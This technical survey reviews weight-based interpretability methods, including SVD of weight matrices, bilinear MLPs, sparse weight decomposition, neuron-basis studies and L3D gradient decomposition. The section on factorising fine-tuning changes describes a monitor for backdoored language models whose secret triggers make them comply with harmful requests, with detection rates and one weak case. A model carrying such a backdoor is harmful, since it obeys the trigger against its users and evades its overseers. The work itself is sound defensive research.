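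Principal component analysis and several other classical methods have the same limit on the number of pieces. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that this rules them out for finding more than m feature directions in an m-dimensional space, which takes more than m components. Learned rank-one subcomponents and sparse factorisations, both described in later sections, can have as many pieces as needed, but the matrix alone cannot determine which of these candidate pieces are right.

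However, superposition in the residual stream does not by itself make SVD fail. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, added an attention head to the type of toy model that produced the pentagon. They gave it 20 features in 10 dimensions and trained the head to attend whenever one particular feature was present at the querying position and another at the position it could draw on. The query-key product ended up with a single large singular value, whose two directions matched the two features. They also proved that, in this setting, the direction for a feature x is proportional to

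(XXᵀ)⁻¹x

where the columns of X are all the features that can occur at that position. If the features spread evenly, XXᵀ is a multiple of the identity and the match is exact. The pentagon's columns meet this condition, so a head that had to detect only one of the five features would have a singular direction exactly along it. SVD fails on the encoder because that matrix has to handle all five.

The result extends to heads that use several pairs of features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, training pushed the 40 relevant features to right angles with one another, and each matched a singular direction. When a head needed more features than it had dimensions, some features shared a direction, but most singular directions still matched a feature.

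Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Franco and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If singular directions match features, only a few pieces should account for a head's attention to a given token. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, one to four pieces were typically enough in the heads responsible for the name task. This concentration disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular directions but kept the singular values unchanged. The test is indirect, and some heads showed the effect only weakly, but it is good evidence that the directions are more than a mathematical convenience.

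### Why size is a poor guide

SVD ranks pieces by how much they contribute to the matrix, which can differ from how much they contribute to the network's behaviour. Franco and colleagues found that the pieces with the smallest singular values often contributed most to a head's attention. *Small Singular Values Matter* compared the weights of pretrained transformers with random matrices and found signs of learning among the smallest singular values as well as the largest.

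*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) factorised the changes that training made to each weight matrix and rebuilt the network from the largest pieces. With 50 pieces per matrix, the rebuilt network kept about 88% of the total squared size of the changes but still performed at chance. Performance began to recover at around 80 to 100 pieces, so discarding everything after the first 50 as noise would have lost the learned algorithm.

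The nonlinearity that follows a matrix is one reason for the mismatch. When only feature 1 is active in the pentagon network, the squares of the five readings before the ReLU add up to 2.50, and the two negative readings contribute 1.31 of that. The ReLU then sets those two to zero. More than half of the sum of squares that SVD tries to capture therefore comes from entries that have no effect on this output. Bushnaq and colleagues liken their method to an SVD that allows more pieces than the matrix's rank and takes the later nonlinearities into account.

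Manvi and Tajreen split each matrix into blocks of columns, applied SVD to each block, and measured the average share of the layer's real output that lay along each direction. In one attention layer, the average was 0.38 for the blocks and 0.10 for an SVD of the whole matrix. They conclude that a single SVD summarises the matrix poorly, but their measure favours the blocks. The directions from a single SVD are perpendicular, so their shares can't add up to more than 1. The default settings give eight directions here, so the average can't exceed 0.125. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same part of the output can be counted several times. An average of 0.10 means that the eight directions from the single SVD together account for about 80% of the output, which is a good summary.

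Whole-matrix SVD still has a large speed advantage. *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* factorises the MLP matrices of GPT-2 models into pairs of directions, one that detects a pattern and one that produces an effect. It reports finding the dominant pathways orders of magnitude faster than methods that train a sparse dictionary.

### Removing the nonlinearity

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, took a different approach and changed the network to make its weights easier to analyse. Many current language models have gated MLPs, which compute two linear maps of the input, apply a nonlinear function to one of them, and multiply the results entry by entry. A bilinear MLP omits the nonlinear function:

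y = P[(Wx) ⊙ (Vx)]

where W, V and P are matrices and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If wₐ and vₐ are the rows of W and V, then the output in any chosen direction u is

u·y = Σₐ cₐ(wₐ·x)(vₐ·x) = xᵀQx

where cₐ is entry a of Pᵀu. The order of the two factors makes no difference, so Q can be a symmetric matrix, ½Σₐ cₐ(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ). Every symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, …, directions that it only stretches or flips, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … as the factors. This gives

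u·y = Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·x)²

The sum is an exact description of how the whole layer, including its multiplication step, produces that output.

Suppose a layer has to detect that two features are both present, and computes the product x₁x₂. Its eigenvalues are ½ and −½, and the formula becomes

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

If only one feature is present at strength 1, the two terms are ¼ and −¼, which cancel. If both are present at that strength, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

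Pearce and colleagues found this pattern in a small language model trained on children's stories. They used a sparse autoencoder to find output features. One was active after negations such as "not" and promoted positive words such as "good". Its matrix had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A feature for negative words activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancelled unless a negation was also present. An approximation using only these two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation. The researchers say they chose this example for its clarity, but two eigenvectors also approximated most other features well, with correlations above 0.75 when the feature was active.

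On images of handwritten digits, the main eigenvectors for each digit looked like its strokes and were similar across training runs. Keeping only a handful per digit preserved almost all of the accuracy. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors were concentrated on stray pixels near the edge of the image, and the researchers used these eigenvectors to construct patterns that made the network misclassify digits.

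Pearce and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. The network had to label an image "true" if it resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The trained weights had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the target picture. Squaring the dot product removes its sign, so one eigenvector can detect both the picture and its negative. The test came from a public challenge whose network had a different architecture, so they had to train a bilinear network on the same task. They recovered the rule but did not decompose the original network.

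Bilinear layers reduce performance only slightly. In a six-layer language model trained on a fixed amount of data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, a widely used gated layer. SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's loss with 6% less data. With equal training time, the losses were almost the same, at 1.337 for the bilinear model and 1.336 for SwiGLU. The researchers also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its nonlinear function during further training. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy given the same training without the conversion, and the gap was still shrinking.

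The method has two larger limitations. First, someone has to choose the output direction u. A shallow classifier has one for each label, but inside a deep language model Pearce and colleagues took the directions from sparse autoencoders, which makes the method depend on activations again. The quality of the autoencoder mattered a great deal. When they trained one for 16 times as long, the average correlation with the two-eigenvector approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's reconstruction error hardly changed. Second, the eigenvectors for any one output are perpendicular, so if an output depends on many overlapping features, they can fail in the same way as the two singular directions of the pentagon.

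### Factorising what fine-tuning changed

SVD is more reliable when the matrix contains only a few things to find. Subtracting the weights of a base model from those of a fine-tuned version leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on pictures of flowers, pets or birds and factorised the differences. Most of the singular directions matched the subject of the training pictures. For flowers, the concepts included "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower".

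Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned this idea into a way of monitoring language models. For each matrix that writes to the residual stream, they compute

ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

and keep the first 20 output directions of its SVD, which makes 40 per layer. While the model runs, they measure the cosine similarity between its activations and each direction, and record the highest and lowest values so far. An input that falls outside the recorded range in any direction raises an alarm. If ordinary inputs keep coming from the same source, the nth one has at most a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low in a given direction. With t directions, the rate of false alarms is therefore at most about 2t/n, and it falls as the monitor sees more traffic.

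They tested the monitor on models with backdoors, in which a secret trigger phrase makes the model comply with harmful requests. The researchers know the trigger, so they can check whether the monitor detects it. In eight of nine setups, it flagged between 93% and 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in ordinary traffic. The monitor was less consistent on models trained to forget a subject, flagging 95% and 91% of responses about the forgotten material in two of these models but only 36% in a third.

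Zhong and Raghunathan compared their monitor with two alternatives on five of the backdoored models. One measures how far the fine-tuned model's activations differ from the base model's. The other, BEAT, treats the model as a black box. The table shows the percentage of triggered prompts each method detected, with false alarms on at most about 2% of ordinary prompts.

| Model | Directions from weight differences | Size of activation differences | BEAT |
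|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 97.4 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 100.0 | 11.5 | 32.0 |
| 4 | 100.0 | 51.8 | 2.9 |
| 5 | 100.0 | 19.8 | 8.0 |

They also tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most. It separated triggered from ordinary prompts when the data included 313 triggered examples, but not when there were only 10. An activation-based method can learn a backdoor's direction only from data that triggers the backdoor, which the defender usually doesn't have. The weights contain the backdoor whether or not anyone has triggered it. The same argument should apply to sparse autoencoders, although the table does not include one.

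The monitor is only partly a weight-based method, because it takes its directions from the weights but then measures activations along them. It also needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan factorised the fine-tuned weights without subtracting the base weights, detection ranged from perfect to almost random. The known trigger is also a weaker ground truth than the pentagon's five columns. Testing with the trigger can show that some direction responds to the backdoor, but not that SVD has isolated the mechanism behind it.

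There is some causal evidence that the directions matter. In a model trained to forget hazardous biology, removing the activations' components along selected directions recovered 77% of the original model's score on a test of that knowledge and had little effect on general knowledge.

Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to look for unknown changes in three popular chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model label each direction based on the conversations that gave it the most extreme readings. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions with labels about emoji, while the other two models had one and two. In a separate test, Qwen used emoji in half of its replies, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. Between 2% and 4% of the fine-tuning data for OLMo, one of the other models, concerned politics, but none of OLMo's directions had a political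 label. The researchers suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour, but the method may also have missed a change. The absence of a label is therefore not good evidence that fine-tuning left a behaviour unchanged.

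## Neurons and sparse weights as ready-made parts

SVD takes its pieces directly from the weights, but each piece usually connects every input coordinate to every output coordinate. Several groups argue that simpler parts are available without learning a dictionary. Some split trained weights into sparse pieces, and some train a network with very few weights from the start. Others have returned to single neurons, which much of the field had stopped treating as useful parts.

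### Splitting a trained matrix into sparse pieces

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, W ≈ AB. They write the layer's input h as a row vector, so the factorised layer computes

hAB = Σᵢ (h·aᵢ)bᵢ

where aᵢ is column i of A and bᵢ is row i of B. Each term is a rank-one unit that reads some of the input coordinates and writes to some of the output coordinates. The nonzero entries of aᵢ and bᵢ are the unit's edges.

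Sparse Weight Decomposition (SWD) caps the total number of edges and minimises the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over activations h from a sample of text, so it spends its edges on the directions in which the model's activations usually lie. A version that needs no text minimises the squared difference between W and AB instead. Finding the best factors exactly is computationally infeasible, so the researchers use a heuristic from model compression:

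1. Hold B fixed and fit A by regularised least squares.
2. Set all but the largest entries of A to zero. Repeat both steps, with a correction term that pulls the fitted version and the cut version together.
3. Hold A fixed and do the same for B, then keep alternating.
4. Freeze A and the positions of the zeros, and refit the remaining entries of B.

To find a circuit for a task, they estimate how much each unit contributes to the task margin, which is the score of the right answers minus the score of the wrong ones, and select the top k units. They test whether the selected units are sufficient by holding all the others at their average activations, and whether they are necessary by holding the selected units at their averages instead. They measure a circuit's size by the number of edges its units have. The four tasks include the name task that Ahmad and colleagues used and a similar one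 about larger numbers.

The first tests replaced one MLP output matrix in GPT-2 Small. With half as many edges as the matrix has entries, SWD came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of text, while a transcoder needed about a million. At equal loss, SWD's circuits needed far fewer edges to reach the same sufficiency and necessity on all four tasks. The result held for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and for one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B. SWD also beat a variant of VPD, the method that Bushnaq and colleagues used to decompose their language model. The original VPD never reached a comparable loss on a single matrix, so the researchers changed its training objective for the circuit tests. The comparison is therefore limited evidence about VPD as its designers use it.

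Counting edges also favours SWD because it was designed to have few of them. The GPT-2 matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so a typical SVD piece has 3,840 edges. SWD used about 770 units per matrix when Yan and colleagues inspected what its units respond to. With that many units, and half as many edges in total as W has entries, each unit averages about 1,540 edges, which is still a lot for a person to read. Exact SVD did need more edges than SWD in their tests, but part of that gap comes from SWD's built-in sparsity, whether or not its units correspond to mechanisms. They report that SWD's circuits also needed fewer units, so its advantage is not only in the edge count.

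The pentagon network shows why a decomposition with few edges may not match the ground truth. The network's encoder has ten entries. Splitting it into its five columns takes 15 edges, because each unit reads one feature and writes to two dimensions. Splitting it into its two rows is just as accurate and takes only 12. When only feature 1 is present, the five-column version uses one unit with three edges, while the two-row version uses both units and all 12 edges. SWD counts the edges in the whole matrix, not those in use on a given input, so its objective does not favour the five ground-truth columns.

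Some units look meaningful. Of six highly ranked units in the circuit for larger numbers, four responded to numbers, quantities or measurements in unrelated text. In one attention head, the factorised version closely reproduced the original attention pattern, with an average KL divergence of 0.04. Ablating a single query unit changed the pattern by 2.50 and sent most of the attention to the first token. Yan and colleagues chose this head after searching for strong interactions, and they warn against treating every unit as independent or as having one meaning.

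### Training with few weights

SWD makes a network sparse after training, when the network may already have spread its concepts over many coordinates. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead impose sparsity during training. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero. The share of weights they keep falls gradually from 100% to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also keep only about one activation in four. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which discourages the network from spreading a concept over many of them.

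The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, the researchers trained an on/off mask over the model's neurons and channels to find the smallest circuit that still performed well. They held everything outside the circuit at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact badly damaged performance on its task.

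One circuit predicts whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early MLP has one neuron that is positive for both kinds of opening mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its main components have only 41 edges in total, including those outside the circuit, so Gao and colleagues think that someone could have understood it without data from the task.

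The researchers used their account of another circuit to predict errors they had not yet seen. The model detects nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, so a long list should dilute the average and make the model fail to detect the nesting. The model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it tests the mechanism on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it. However, they analysed only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. In the more complex circuits, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

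Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. For a fixed number of total weights, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A wider model improves this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the approach to produce frontier models.

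They have therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained a four-layer sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate its activations to and from those of a four-layer dense model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second test had a weaker effect. They point out that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so this method again relies on a learned dictionary. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies the sparse models themselves and examines what each weight does, without choosing a task first.

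Yan and colleagues compared the two approaches to sparsity. They used SWD to factorise all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, then adjusted the nonzero entries, which reduced the loss from 3.90 to 3.44. A model trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45. SWD used 20.6 million tokens and the sparse model 2.9 billion, not counting the text on which OpenAI originally trained GPT-2. SWD's circuits were better on two of the four tasks and about as good on the other two. But both networks kept nearly a third of their weights, and the sparse model had no limit on its activations, so the experiment doesn't test the much sparser models in which Gao and colleagues found their clearest circuits.

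### Back to neurons

A neuron needs no factorisation. It reads fixed directions of the residual stream and adds a fixed vector back, scaled by its activation. In a gated MLP, the activation is

a = σ(g·x)(u·x)

where g and u are the neuron's two input vectors and σ(z) is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. When the gate is open, a is therefore close to

(g·x)(u·x) = ¼((u + g)·x)² − ¼((u − g)·x)²

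The same identity explained how a bilinear layer detects two features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) conclude that a strong positive activation is selective for the direction u + g and a strong negative one for u − g. They count each neuron as two units, one for each sign. Otherwise, a neuron can seem to have two unrelated functions merely because its activation can be positive or negative.

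Some of the first evidence that neurons could compete with learned features came from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce. The paper studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" rather than "is". Earlier comparisons had measured an MLP's output after its second matrix, which mixes the neurons together. Measuring the neurons before this mixing gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The researchers attribute this to the nonlinearity, which acts on each neuron separately and so favours features that line up with individual neurons. No nonlinearity acts separately on each coordinate of the residual stream. This is a weakness in SWD, because its units have to be sparse in those coordinates as well.

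Neurons still performed slightly worse than SAE latents until the team also changed how it estimated each neuron's effect. For each input, the new method treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers, so it needs only one gradient calculation. With this method, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb when every other neuron was held at its average. Ablating those 200 removed nearly all of that preference. These results matched those of circuits made of SAE latents.

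Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with informative descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found with a cross-layer transcoder in a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state. The test does not show that the other 234 neurons are equally readable, and the researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

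These experiments show that a few neurons can control a behaviour, but not whether a typical neuron has one job. Three groups have answered that question in different ways. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B at the interpretability company Goodfire. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. About 90% of these had one main job, about 7% had two related ones, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation has to be before the audit ignores it.

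In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) grouped a neuron's activations by their causes and effects rather than by whether the texts seemed similar. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Most neurons had a single group, or one group with nearly all of the causal effect. Using only a neuron's description, a judge model distinguished passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy for a neuron about Colorado, for example, and they also ran harder ones. Activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating a neuron, but only where the neuron was strongly active.

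*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons write. It uses the J-lens from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The J-lens estimates how a change at one layer affects the final token scores on average, so it accounts for what later layers do to a direction, unlike the direct vocabulary readings that failed in Gemma's early layers. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has two unrelated jobs if judged by the texts that activate it, but only one if judged by its output. The 90% and 99% figures therefore measure different things, and the second is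 an easier standard to meet because a neuron can have many jobs and still do only one at a time.

### Does this refute superposition?

Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for polysemantic neurons, at least in InceptionV1, the image model in which Cammarata and Olah first described it. Their example was a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of neurons for dogs, but Cammarata later found that no later neuron uses that combination. After architectural improvements, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the model's last layer were easy to interpret. When these networks had less capacity, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, instead of mixing unrelated ones. In language models, neurons that seemed to mix concepts had often extended what they first detected. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally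 "do it yourself".

The pentagon network, by contrast, represents five unrelated features in two hidden dimensions. No nonlinearity acts on those dimensions, so they resemble the residual stream more than a layer of neurons. Clean neurons would not rule out superposition in the residual stream, and would even make it likely. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons in different layers share one set of directions. Even if a hundred neurons shared each concept, there would be about 4,600 concepts, more than the number of dimensions, so their directions would have to overlap. The new evidence still weakens the claim that researchers must undo superposition before they can study an MLP.

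It weakens that claim mainly for strong activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons as easy to interpret as transcoder latents at their strongest activations, but clearly less so when they included weaker ones. Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations hardly matter, because ablating the weakest 92.2% in the experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested this on 23 models, allowing the same increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needs on each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, so a neuron can be easy to label and still belong to a computation too large to follow. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorts tokens. inneratom-ai has not yet run that check on the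 model Goodfire used.

The choice of text also matters. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that the field set out to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour in new situations. A description that holds on ordinary text may not hold in those situations.

### The case for learning parts anyway

Learned dictionaries still capture patterns that individual neurons don't. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder latent was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never was. The transcoder also reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet, found that 82% of the SAE features it examined had no neuron with a correlation above 0.3. It also found that randomly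 chosen neurons were harder to interpret than randomly chosen features.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's other results complicate that case. In late layers, more than half of all latent activations came from latents whose input and output directions closely matched a single neuron. This is compatible with the 82%, because these latents make up a much smaller share of the dictionary but are active more than ten times as often as the others. They also account for most of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's, the property that exposed the false mechanism in Olah's toy model. With a linear correction to the output, the 50 or so strongest neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, despite reconstructing the activations less accurately. Transcoders may therefore learn some details of the activations that don't affect what the model does.

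The researchers also write that only the neuron-like latents recur when they retrain a transcoder, but their counts support this less well for large dictionaries. With 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in a second training run, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million latents, 22,000 had a close match, and 10,500 of those matched a neuron. More than half of the recurring latents in the larger dictionary therefore matched no neuron, so training may be finding some stable structure that isn't visible in individual neurons.

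Attention is a bigger gap, because attention heads have no neurons. Arora and colleagues' circuit-tracing method also holds attention patterns fixed, so, like attribution graphs, it can't explain why a head attended to "Dallas". SWD and weight-sparse training cover attention, but so far their evidence there comes from a few selected heads and circuits.

Describing individual neurons also doesn't show how to group the parts of a computation. If ten neurons together approximate x², as in the Apollo researchers' example, each might have a clear description, but none of the descriptions would mention squaring. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, most of which stood for concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are distributed but still readable. A list of these neurons can show which concepts the model draws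 on, but it is not the single vector that Braun and colleagues are looking for.

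## Decomposing the gradient of the loss into subnetworks

A mechanism that spans several weight matrices may not match any single neuron or singular direction, because each of these belongs to one place in the network. Researchers can also start from the network's behaviour and ask which changes to the weights would alter the output on a given input. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) does this with a method called L3D. The method computes the gradient of a loss with respect to the weights for one input at a time. It then learns a set of directions in parameter space, called subnetworks, such that a few of them are enough to reconstruct any one gradient.

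### Weight changes that make no difference

The loss landscape is the loss as a function of the weights. Near a trained network, it is flat in many directions. Suppose that changing two weights by u and v raises the loss by (u + v)². Increasing one weight and decreasing the other by the same amount then leaves the loss unchanged. Researchers call this freedom degeneracy. Attention heads are highly degenerate because many different pairs of query and key matrices give exactly the same attention scores.

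Degeneracy is a problem for anyone who reads weights directly. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes weights and activations as an obscured view of what the network computes. Researchers can correct for degeneracy that follows from the architecture, as in attention heads. But singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics, predicts more degeneracy in trained networks that generalise well.

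The theory measures degeneracy with the local learning coefficient, λ. Near the trained weights, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks. If the data fix all d weights, λ is d/2, and every free direction lowers it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the loss (u + v)² as an example. The settings within ε form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ even though there are two weights. Dividing ε by 100 makes the strip's area 10 times smaller, but the area would become 100 times smaller if both weights mattered independently. The coefficient also determines how many bits it takes to store the weights to a given accuracy, according to *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025).

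This kind of degeneracy holds across all of the training data. Chrisman and colleagues add that a network probably has more degeneracy on any subset of the data. If the network uses a mechanism only on some inputs, changing the weights behind that mechanism won't affect the network's behavior on the others. Directions in weight space that matter on only a few inputs are therefore good candidates for the network's parts.

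### The algorithm

L3D needs a loss for each input. The correct answer would be one possible target, but Chrisman and colleagues measure how far the output is from the network's output on some other input. For a network f with trained weights W₀, each training step works as follows:

1. Pair each input x in a batch with a reference output yᵣ, the network's output on another input drawn at random.
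2. Compute the gradient of the divergence D between the two outputs, g = ∇_W D(f(x, W), yᵣ), at W = W₀. D is a normalised squared error for networks that output numbers and the KL divergence for those that output probabilities.
3. Convert the gradient into one number per subnetwork, c = V_in g.
4. Keep the largest numbers in the batch, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero. This gives c′.
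5. Convert back to parameter space, ĝ = V_out c′.
6. Adjust V_in and V_out to reduce the error L = ‖g − ĝ‖ / ‖g‖, then rescale each column of V_out to length 1.

The columns of V_out are the subnetworks. Chrisman and colleagues considered two other references, a uniform output and the average output. The first would favour subnetworks that make outputs unusually high or low, and the second might not resemble any output the network produces. All three choices seemed to work in early trials on toy networks, though the researchers did not test this rigorously.

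L3D resembles a sparse autoencoder trained on gradients, which contain information that activations lack. At a single position, the gradient for a weight matrix is the outer product of the activation that enters the matrix and the derivative of D with respect to the matrix's output. That derivative depends on everything later layers do with the output. In the Apollo researchers' example of ten neurons that together approximate x², the derivative with respect to those neurons' activations lies exactly along the one direction that the next matrix reads.

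A network with two weights shows what the method looks for. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the trained weights are 2 and 3, and D is the squared error, so

g = 2(f − yᵣ)(x₁, x₂)

For the input (1, 0), the gradient lies entirely along the first weight, whatever the reference. The table compares two pairs of subnetworks when L3D can keep only one number per input. The first pair is the two weights, and the second is the diagonal directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2.

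| Input | Output | Reference | Gradient | Error, separate weights | Error, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 3 | (−2, 0) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (0, 1) | 3 | 2 | (0, 2) | 0 | 0.71 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 2 | (6, 6) | 0.71 | 0 |

Either pair can rebuild every gradient if L3D keeps both numbers, so the pairs differ only when the limit forces it to drop one. If the two inputs rarely occur together, L3D favors the separate weights. If they always occur together, one diagonal direction is enough, and L3D would treat the two weights as a single mechanism. The decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

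The values 2 and 3 do not appear in the subnetworks because L3D finds directions in which the weights could change but does not measure how much of each direction the network contains. It also treats a direction and its opposite as the same subnetwork. Subnetworks do not have to add up to the network's weights, unlike the parameter components that Braun and colleagues look for.

Storing a full-size direction for every subnetwork would take too much memory, so L3D uses a low-rank form called a Tucker decomposition. For a matrix, this is

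V = AGBᵀ

where G is a small core matrix and A and B are tall, narrow ones. A direction for a 256-by-256 matrix has 65,536 entries. With a 25-by-25 core, L3D stores 13,425 numbers instead. Convolutional layers, whose weights form arrays with more than two dimensions, need one narrow matrix for each dimension. Chrisman and colleagues also expect real mechanisms to have low rank, because each one handles fewer features than the whole network does.

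To find the inputs on which subnetwork k matters, they average the size of its entry in V_in g over many reference outputs. To test what it does, they move the weights along it and run the network again:

f(x, W + δv)

where v is the subnetwork and δ sets the distance. If v is a separate mechanism, the output should change on the inputs that use it and on few others. This was largely the case in the toy networks, where L3D also recovered most of the expected subnetworks.

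### Trials on a language model and an image model

Chrisman and colleagues then decomposed one attention block of TinyStories-8M, a language model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They call it block 7 in the text but list the weights of block 4 in their settings. They learned 100 subnetworks from 10,000 short texts and kept a tenth of the numbers in each batch, or about ten subnetworks per text. The reconstruction error was 40%, measured as a ratio of lengths, so the reconstruction missed about 16% of the gradients' squared length.

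Many of the subnetworks correspond to recognisable patterns. One matters most for texts that end in "Thank", where it affects the score for "you". Another matters for texts that end in "Once upon", and a third for texts such as "Lily and", where a second child's name should follow. The researchers say they cherry-picked the ten examples in the main text, but they also list the other active subnetworks and judge most of them interpretable. Some cover more than one pattern. The texts that one subnetwork affects most include "shook his", which should continue with "head", and "look at each", which should continue with "other". With only 100 subnetworks for a whole attention block, some are likely to combine patterns.

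The second trial used a block of MobileNetV3-Small, a compact image classifier. The reconstruction error was lower, at 23%, but about 40% of the subnetworks were dead, meaning L3D never selected them. Some of the rest responded to animal faces, colours or backgrounds. Many were harder to interpret than those in the language model, despite the lower error.

These trials show only that L3D runs on real networks and finds patterns that people recognise. The researchers describe the results as primarily qualitative and did little tuning. They did not compare the subnetworks with random directions or with features from a sparse autoencoder, and they report moving weights along subnetworks only in toy networks. They chose an attention block because methods based on activations struggle with attention. However, a list of texts and predicted words does not explain why a head attends to one token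 rather than another.

L3D may also spread a mechanism that the network uses on every input over several subnetworks, because it rewards directions that the network doesn't need for most inputs. Chrisman and colleagues ask whether a decomposition should include this kind of "scaffolding" at all.

### From small changes to large ones

L3D computes every gradient at the trained weights, which shows the effect of a very small change, but removing a mechanism takes a larger one. The size of the change doesn't matter in the two-weight network, because changing the first weight never affects the output for the input (0, 1). In a network with a ReLU, a larger change can have an effect that the gradient doesn't show. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(wx − 1) with w = 0.5 outputs zero when x = 1, and its gradient with respect to w is also zero, but raising w to 2 makes the output 1.

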